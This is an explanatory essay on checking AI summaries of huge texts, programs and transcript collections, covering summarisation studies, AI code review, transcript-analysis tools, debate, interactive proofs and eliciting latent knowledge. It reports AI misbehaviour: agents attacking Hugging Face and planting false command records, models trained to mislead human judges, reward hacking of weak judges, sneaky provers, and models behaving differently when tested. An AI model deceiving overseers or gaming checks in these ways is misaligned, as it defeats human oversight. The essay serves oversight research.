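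These odds apply only to details that the model tries to keep. The final summary has room for one word in every million, so the model must drop nearly everything, and it must choose what to keep before processing the other parts. In a detective story, a muddy boot in the third chapter may seem trivial until someone confesses in the last. GPT-3 received its summaries of earlier passages along with each new passage, but those summaries didn't show which details would matter later. If a reader needs two separate details to see a connection, and each has a 53% chance of surviving, both will survive only about 28% of the time.

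Another method is to read the parts in order and keep updating a single summary, which *BookAsSumQA* (2025) calls incremental updating. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) points out that merging one part at a time puts the earliest material through many more rewrites, each of which may lose or distort something. A billion words would make 100,000 parts of 10,000 words each. Even if a detail had a 99.99% chance of surviving each update, a detail from the first part would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of reaching the final summary.

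Merging can also spread errors, because the model combines lower-level summaries without the original text and so can't check their claims against it. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify confabulations. At each merge, they gave the model relevant passages from the source, either instead of the lower-level summaries or as evidence for correcting them. With Meta's Llama 3.1 models, this consistently worked better than ordinary merging on legal and narrative texts.

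Keeping the lower levels also helps, because a reader who doubts a claim in the final summary can trace it to the original passage if each summary cites the ones below it. In the billion-word example, this would mean reading six summaries and one passage, or 16,000 words, which takes a little over an hour. *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes a system called RAPTOR that keeps every level and answers each question from the level with the right amount of detail. RAPTOR also groups passages by similarity instead of position, so one summary can cover related passages from distant chapters. It raised accuracy on a reading test by 20 percentage points. But none of this shows readers what the summary left out, because they can trace only the claims it includes.

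### Reading everything at once

Context windows are now much larger. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) uses two models with million-token windows, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, on books as long as *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has about half a million words. A model that reads a whole book at once doesn't have to rewrite its own summaries, and it can connect details from distant parts of the book. It still has to choose what to include, and it may overlook parts of the text.

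*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested AI summaries of 16 novels, most of them published after the models were trained. GPT-4o listed 22,333 key facts from the novels and sorted them into central themes, supporting points and fine details. Six models then received each whole novel and wrote summaries in answer to 814 questions, each about a particular passage.

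| Kind of fact | Share that the summaries included |
|---|---|
| Central themes | 76–95% |
| Supporting points | 43–64% |
| Fine details | 11–38% |

The last row is not simply a failure rate, because a summary is supposed to leave out some details. But longer summaries did not include more details, and the models were worse at recalling details from the middle of a book than from its beginning or end.

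The summaries also contained many errors. Depending on the model and the type of question, the automated judge accepted only 45% to 64% of the sentences as accurate. It compared each sentence with the passage the question was about, so it may have rejected some claims supported elsewhere in the book. Judging against the full text was not a reliable alternative, because an earlier method that used GPT-4o to do this agreed with experts only 53% of the time, little better than guessing.

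Most of these models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. False claims also have causes other than the length of a text. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), three models summarised individual clinical trial records, and all of them regularly added claims not in the record. On a scale where 3 meant fully faithful, the summaries averaged 2.73 for handling statistics correctly but 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. One person assigned these scores after reading 51 summaries.

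A million tokens is about 750,000 words, so a billion words would fill more than 1,300 context windows of that size. A model could shorten the text in each window a thousandfold and finish in two or three levels instead of six. If a detail had a 90% chance of surviving each level, it would survive them all at least 73% of the time. But each level would discard 999 of every 1,000 words, and Deng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect fine details to survive that often.

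### Explaining whole programs

The original version of Bun, at roughly 5.4 million words, is at least seven times too long for a million-token window, so systems that explain programs of this size also work in parts. *CodeWiki* (2025) presents a system that documents a whole repository (the collection of files that make up a program) and draws diagrams of how the parts depend on one another. It scored 68.79% on a test its developers designed, and did 4.73% better on average than DeepWiki, a commercial system. AI agents graded the documentation against lists of what it should contain.

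*Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (2026) criticises using AI judges to evaluate software documentation, because their criteria are often vague and they know little about the repository. It instead measures how well the documentation helps answer questions about the program. Documentation from the best system raised an AI agent's success rate at fixing reported problems by 20%, although the source code still contained useful information that the documentation lacked.

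This is a better test, but it shows only what an AI agent can do with the documentation. An agent can search thousands of pages in minutes, so documentation that helps it may still be too long for a person to read.

Studies with human programmers have had mixed results. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that places short explanations beside code an AI has just written. Programmers who used Ivie answered 90.2% of questions about the code correctly, compared with 65.0% for those who could ask a chatbot in the same editor. Both groups could get AI explanations, so the difference probably came from how and when the explanations appeared.

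In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), programmers performed better on tasks in an existing program when they used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but they understood the program no better. Several said they had used Copilot to write code, not to understand it. One said they could work "without having to think or understand" what the new code was interacting with. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding.

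These findings are compatible because explanations can help people who are trying to understand a program, while an assistant that does the work removes much of the reason to try. The experiments also provide little evidence about very large programs. *TARS* (2026), for example, tests explanations that adapt to the reader, using 18 people and four snippets of Java code. People who understand snippets better may still not know how half a million lines fit together.

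Explanations can also make people more confident without making them better informed. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that people saw an AI reviewer as more capable and reliable when explanations appeared beside the relevant lines. Explanations in separate comments had no significant effect on trust. Trust should depend on whether the explanations are right, which their placement doesn't affect.

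### What one engineer read

The rewrite of Bun shows how someone can take responsibility for a program without reading all of it. Over 11 days in May 2026, one engineer, Sumner, had up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translate the program from Zig into Rust. Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at its fastest, and the final change added just over a million lines. At the speed of ordinary prose, about 24 lines a minute, a person would need about 700 hours to read them, longer than the 264 hours the whole project lasted.

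Sumner concentrated on the process that produced the code. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig, then read the guide Claude wrote from that discussion. For each piece of code, one copy of Claude translated it and at least two others looked for mistakes. These reviewers saw only the new code, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner read their findings to check that they were catching real differences between the two versions, and he compared a lot of the code side by side himself. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions instead of correcting each case by hand.

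Sumner relied on tests for the rest. Bun already had a large test suite, and because it was written in a third language, TypeScript, it could run on both versions. On one operating system, the tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the new version only after every test had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that none were being skipped.

The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. The whole test suite had passed, so the tests presumably missed them. One fault came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Rust removes that kind of line from the version that users receive, but this line also updated a list of files, so automatic page reloading sometimes failed without it. A person comparing the code in the two languages could easily have missed this.

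Another fault was easier to see because a comment in the code marked the unfinished work. Claude had set a storage limit to a temporary value, and nobody replaced it. As a result, the maximum number of long filenames fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

The result was good enough for wide use. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) independently found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has a reason to present the project as a success, but he also describes its mistakes in detail.

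Few projects have such favourable conditions. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the tests already existed. The translation also kept the old structure, so anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust, according to Sumner. His team understood the Zig code mainly because they had written it. A team that asked AI to write a new program of the same size would start with neither the tests nor the understanding.

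### Review falls behind writing

Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague reads before they become part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. After ten months, that number had nearly doubled, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

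The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

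Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without any comment, both before and after. They may have read the code, but a silent approval is no evidence that they understood it.

Code quality did not clearly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a fix soon after AI-written code than to submit a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss faults, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so results at other companies may differ.

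*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers in open-source projects for AI research were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether the code was written by people or AI. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that the volume of AI-assisted work tires them and leads them to review it superficially or not at all. Some organisations have stopped human review entirely. The software company StrongDM, for example, tells its AI agents that people must not review the code.

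### Sorting large collections

With a collection of a million conversations, people usually want to know what kinds of conversation it contains and how common each kind is. *Clio* (2024) describes a system Anthropic built to answer such questions about its users' chats.

Clio first has a language model write short descriptions of each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wanted done. A second model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then groups similar embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. A language model summarises each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters in levels from general to specific, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to "assistance writing a dark comedy".

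A computer can count the conversations in each cluster, so a reader can learn how common each kind is without relying on a model's impression, as they would with a prose summary. But the clusters depend on the descriptions. If the descriptions record only the topic, a patient answer and a rude answer to the same question will probably end up in the same cluster.

Clio also leaves out rare cases. To protect users' privacy, it removes small clusters, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio. If 40 conversations in a million involved the same dangerous request, they might form a cluster too small to appear or be grouped into a larger cluster with a harmless label. Anthropic could then find them only by searching another way.

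The research organisation Transluce built a tool called Docent for a related problem, reading transcripts of what AI agents wrote and did during a task. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* describes the original version, which summarised, clustered and searched transcripts. Docent can find behaviour that nobody would have known to search for. In an example from *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, GPT-4o began writing nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeatedly failing a task.

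Later versions use more precise questions. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a method in which a language model reads each transcript separately and answers a question such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A second step groups the answers by cause. Users can refine the question and label some transcripts by hand. Transluce's *Search and clustering* explains that answers can include links to the relevant parts of the transcript. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built and used AI tools that read transcripts to find cheating in its own tests of AI agents.

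Asking a model about each transcript separately keeps rare cases, but it can produce far more false alarms than real cases. Suppose 100 transcripts in a million show some behaviour, and the model finds them all but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,100 transcripts, and only one in 101 of those will show the behaviour. If the model links each flag to a 200-word passage, a person could read all the passages in about 18 working days, which is tedious but possible. Without the links, they would have to read 10,100 whole transcripts.

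### Reading 70,000 messages in six days

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board during an attack on the company Hugging Face. Three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what had happened. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR also published, describes how they read the record.

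OpenAI provided about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of larger files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Many transcripts had millions of tokens. Even at an average of one million tokens each, which is probably too low, the transcripts would take a person 34 working years to read.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at a cost of about $400,000. These agents, which often managed large groups of other agents, sorted the messages into categories, picked out short passages for the investigators to read, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, one person would need more than four of the six days just to read the analysis.

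The choice of transcripts also affected the report. At first the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could miss agents that had used the board for other purposes. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators substantially revised their report as they received more data.

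To find out how complete this set was, they chose 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of that size gives only a rough figure. If 98 of the 100 had matched, for example, the true share could plausibly be from 93% to more than 99%. The sample was also not designed to find rare events. If one message in every 1,000 had revealed something important, a random sample of 100 would have missed all of them about 90% of the time.

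Some of the agents' communication took place outside the record, and most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had planted false records of commands as experiments. The investigators found only small, obvious examples but say they could have missed subtler ones.

The investigators are most worried about their AI readers. They checked as much as they could by hand, but short passages made little sense without a lot of context, so they often had to accept the AI readers' conclusions. Some errors went unnoticed for a long time, and the investigators expect that others remain. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the published account too charitable. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its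 analysis, but are not confident they would have detected any.

Redwood Research says that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors and written much more useful reports. But the investigators had only six days, and they could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI.

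## How to check a summary of something nobody has read

The investigators at OpenAI accepted many of their AI readers' conclusions because they had no time to read the transcripts themselves. Most people who want a summary of something very large are also unable to compare it with the original, so they judge it partly by how convincing it seems. If a developer trains a summariser on such judgments, it learns to write convincing summaries, which may not be accurate.

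Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave 35 people a passage of around 5,000 tokens, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. People had three minutes to choose an answer, though reading the passage at average speed would have taken about 16. Training the model on automatic ratings that imitated human ones hardly changed how often it was right, but people accepted its wrong answers 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0%.

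In a second experiment, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and training the model made them accept faulty programs 18.3 percentage points more often. This was partly predictable, because the researchers had rewarded the model only for passing two simple tests, which is roughly how people in a pilot study had checked programs. The models were small and are now old, but a newer model trained this way would have the same incentive.

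A more capable AI adviser can make judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a single AI model argued for one answer to a question. When the model was stronger, judges agreed with it more often and were less accurate.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI system that has processed the whole original may contain the information a reader needs, but the reader still has to get it out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict that picture correctly.

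The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases.

- A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into terms that people use.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

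The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever the video shows what really happened, so they get the same training score. If a thief fools the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Christiano and colleagues add that the human simulator will score higher if the people who label the training cases ever make mistakes, because it reproduces those mistakes.

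Suppose developers train a summariser on reports short enough for people to check. It might learn to state what a report contains or to write what a checker would accept. These would lead to different summaries only when the material is too long for people to check.

One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, since a human simulator uses only the actions and the video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a bad reporter could defeat this. The reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary a lot but reveal nothing about the tampering.

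*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct during training. If the evaluator would be wrong in even one situation outside the training set, a system that imitates the evaluator can do as well in training as an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that gets the highest possible reward imitates the evaluator.

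When the feedback is always correct, the theorem shows only that training may produce an imitator, not how likely this is. It also doesn't cover methods that choose between systems by looking inside them. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system use the same concepts, which makes the problem easier than it would be for a network that uses concepts people lack.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying strength, then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator would judge the response. This might elicit knowledge from the model that no real evaluator could check. But the model might learn to treat the ideal evaluator as a very careful person, whom a convincing enough false answer would still fool.

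### Random spot checks

A reader who can't check a whole summary can check part of it. Suppose a summary makes 1,000 claims, each with a link to the passage cited as support, and 10 of them are false. If the reader checks 100 claims at random, they will miss all 10 false ones about 35% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to check about 260.

Spot checks are better at estimating how common errors are than at finding a particular error. If 100 random checks find nothing wrong, the reader can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of the claims are false. But if the summary makes 1,000 claims and only the most important one is false, the reader will miss it nine times out of ten.

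Some claims in a summary can't be checked by reading a single passage. If a summary says "the program sends passwords to another computer", it can link to the line that sends them. But the claim "the program never sends passwords anywhere" depends on every line.

Checking the claims in a summary can't reveal what the summary leaves out. To look for omissions, the reader has to pick random passages from the original and see whether the summary accounts for them. This works for common topics, but a small sample will usually miss rare ones.

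Spot checks can work even if the summariser is dishonest, as long as it has to finish the summary before learning which claims the reader will check. They work best against careless errors, which are usually scattered. A dishonest summariser could include one lie among 999 true claims, or leave out a fact without stating anything false.

### Predicting new behaviour

A reader can test a summary of a program or network without reading the original, by using the summary to predict what the system will do and then running the system. Suppose that, according to a summary, a bank's network rejects anyone whose debts exceed half their income. The reader could make up 300 applicants, write down a prediction for each and compare the predictions with the network's decisions.

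The score means little without a comparison. If the network approves 95% of applicants, someone who has never seen the summary can be right 95% of the time by always predicting approval. The summary is useful only to the extent that it helps a reader do better than that.

If all 300 predictions are right, the reader can be fairly confident that the summary is wrong about less than 1% of similar applicants. The test could easily miss a rule that affects one applicant in 10,000, since 300 random applicants would include no such case 97% of the time. It can also miss errors about unusual applicants unless the reader invents some to test. And it can't show whether the network reaches its decisions the way the summary describes, unless the reader also predicts what will happen when someone alters part of the network.

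*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used prediction to test how well language models summarise their own beliefs. The researchers inferred a model's belief about an event from many of its answers and used that belief to predict its other answers. They then made the same predictions using only the probability the model gave when asked directly. For the best models, this probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers, but for weak models it was much less predictive.

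This is encouraging, but a single probability is far simpler than an account of a large computation. And because the test measures consistency, a model that misreported its belief the same way every time could still do well.

Checking a summary's predictions is a good test of a dishonest summariser, because the predictions are compared only with the system's actual behaviour. But this test assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in normal use. That assumption is weak when a model describes itself, since a model that recognised the test could act as its description says until the test was over.

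### Interactive proofs

Interactive proofs, a mathematical technique, offer the strongest protection against a dishonest summariser. A powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier and tries to convince it that a statement is true. If the statement is false, the verifier will almost certainly reject it, whatever the prover does.

The sum-check protocol, from around 1990, is a simple example. The prover claims to have added up a formula's values for every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 40 variables there are about a trillion values, but two variables are enough to show the method. The formula f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 10.

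1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, with x left as a variable. The true answer is 7x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9. The prover needs values that add up to 10, so it has to send something false, such as 8x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 41, while the true one gives 36. The prover must now defend the false claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 41.
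3. The verifier asks for f(5, y) with y left as a variable. The true answer is 16y + 10. The prover again needs something false, such as 21y + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 73. The verifier calculates f(5, 3) for itself, gets 58 and rejects the claim.

The graphs of the true and false formulas are straight lines, which cross at most once. The prover can avoid detection only if the verifier happens to pick the number where they cross. With 40 variables there would be 40 rounds, but the verifier would still calculate only one value of f. If it picked from a billion numbers in each round, a false total for a formula of this kind would go undetected at most one time in 25 million.

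Researchers can translate many computations into sums like this. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a 1992 theorem which implies that interactive proofs can check any computation that uses a moderate amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomically long time to run. Some later protocols also keep the prover's work manageable, and related cryptographic proofs are already widely used.

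An interactive proof, like a proof in Lean, certifies only a formal statement. It could confirm, without the verifier running the chatbot, that a chatbot with certain weights gave certain replies to 10,000 listed requests. Confirming the summary "the chatbot refuses dangerous requests" would also require someone to decide which requests are dangerous, which replies count as refusals, and whether the list resembles what users ask. A dishonest summariser could therefore prove a true formal statement and attach a false English summary to it.

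The computation could include those human decisions as questions that the verifier can put to a person. Chen and colleagues explain that the classical methods then fail, and that no interactive proof can work efficiently for every computation of this kind. In their example, a person has to judge each passage of a long legal contract. If one bad passage makes the whole contract unacceptable, the verifier can't safely skip any passage.

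A verifier can check a computation efficiently if the computation is robust, meaning that its result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments were wrong. Suppose a conclusion could survive errors in 5% of the judgments. If more than 5% are wrong, 60 random checks have a better than 95% chance of finding an error, whether there are a thousand judgments or a billion. The prover has to commit to its claimed answers before it knows which ones the verifier will check, so that it cannot change them afterwards.

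An interactive proof protects the reader even if the prover is dishonest, though some of the faster versions assume only that the prover lacks the computing power to break the cryptography they use. This protection covers only the formal part of the summary, so the reader needs another reason to trust whoever wrote the English part.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that a second AI could help a person check the first through debate. The two systems defend opposing answers, and a human judge decides which is right. Each looks for a flaw in the other's argument, then for a flaw in the reply, until they are disputing something the judge can settle directly. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones, nine rounds are enough to narrow a billion steps to one.

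*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The change's author goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic then picks out one step, which uses code from a library, and says the library does not work as the author claims. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

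Debate could also help catch omissions, because the opponent has access to the whole original and can point to an important passage that the summary leaves out. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how much of a debate a judge has to inspect, and concludes that very few human judgments could be enough even for complex tasks.

Debate can work with AI systems that are not inherently honest, provided that the two systems really compete, their abilities are roughly equal, and lying is harder than exposing a lie. Chen and colleagues doubt that these conditions will always hold, and are most concerned about the last. If two copies of the same model cooperated to hide something, the first condition would fail and the judge would hear no objection.

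### Obfuscated arguments

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people and reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but couldn't say which step was wrong.

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say which part is false. For example, a quick test shows that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 has factors other than 1 and itself, although nobody is known to have found them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, and splits the claim into two parts: there are none below some number X, and there are none at or above X. At least one part must be false, but to say which, the honest debater might have to find a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

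A judge might see through this trick, but Barnes and Christiano found subtler versions for all the physics questions they studied. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, so when one debater insists that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge cannot tell which side is right. The summary "this program is secure" could divide into 1,000 claims about the program's parts, including one false claim that neither AI can locate.

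Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with this. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

Suppose the prover has hidden one false claim among 1,000 and doesn't know where it is. The estimator can give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true, which allows for one error in the whole set. The prover cannot show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable, so its argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover.

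The drawback is that the estimator could give the same answers when all 1,000 claims are true, so a correct argument that needs every step could fail too. The protocol can reliably approve a correct answer only if the prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this requirement is reasonable, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on a long series of exact but fuzzy judgments. The first version of their main theorem contained an error, which they corrected by changing the definition of stability.

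*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and an AI says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so at least a quarter of those the AI listed as supporting it do not. An opponent who checks one listed paper at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie, and ten checks raise that to at least 94%. But if the AI says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one mistake would reverse the result, so the opponent would have to check all 50. Under the new protocol, the opponent can instead win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to single mistakes.

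Debate can greatly reduce the amount of checking needed. If each claim rests on 99 others and there are five levels, the bottom level has about 9.5 billion claims. With a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level, one debate in 1,024 would lead to a false claim at the bottom, so about 3,000 debates would have a 95% chance of exposing the lie. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if its only information about human judgment is the answers people give.

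Debate can check only some kinds of summary. A claim such as "most of these conversations are about programming" rests on many separate pieces of evidence, so a few errors hardly matter. "No part of this program is unsafe" is false if even one part is unsafe, so debate could check it only if there were an argument that did not depend on every part separately.

### Experiments with debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgments people made about little-known technologies. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite sides, and chose again. About half of the people started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. For people who instead heard from a single AI adviser,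 which might argue for either side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages suggest that about 90 people judged these debates, and if everyone guessed, a group of that size would reach 57.6% about one time in ten. The debate therefore seems to have corrected some false beliefs without making people reliable judges. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had earlier compared debate with a single adviser on 121 claims about COVID-19, about which people already held strong and conflicting beliefs.

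Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with input from the proposer alone. Debate made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a general rule. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, which would reduce the computation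 needed to use the method on summaries.

Debate may be more valuable in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, the judge, accepted its solutions. Without a critic, the Gemini model soon learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak of 72.6%. With a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge to reject solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

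The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs its objections grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real error.

Scoring the judges in all of these experiments required questions with known answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about summaries of things nobody has read. The errors in such summaries, and the arguments about them, may be harder to follow.

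### Training for checkability

Developers can also train a model to write text that is easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a training game between a small model, the verifier, and larger models called provers. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned them for incorrect solutions that fooled it. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, so the verifier kept facing better attempts to fool it.

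People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, so writing that was easier for a small model to check was also easier for people. But they became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training had also made that prover better at misleading people. A reader who did not know which prover had written a solution could not treat its clarity as evidence that it was correct.

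Later work gives little reason to assume that clear text is true. Elasky and colleagues describe prover-verifier games as making reasoning easier to follow, but not making conclusions more accurate. Rewarding truth directly can make text vague, as Bazzani and Mossing found with their descriptions of activations.

Training with this method also requires knowing which solutions are correct. For summaries, developers could train the summariser on texts and programs small enough for people to read, then apply it to larger ones. This assumes that the summariser stays honest when nobody can check the result, but a human simulator would have passed the same training.
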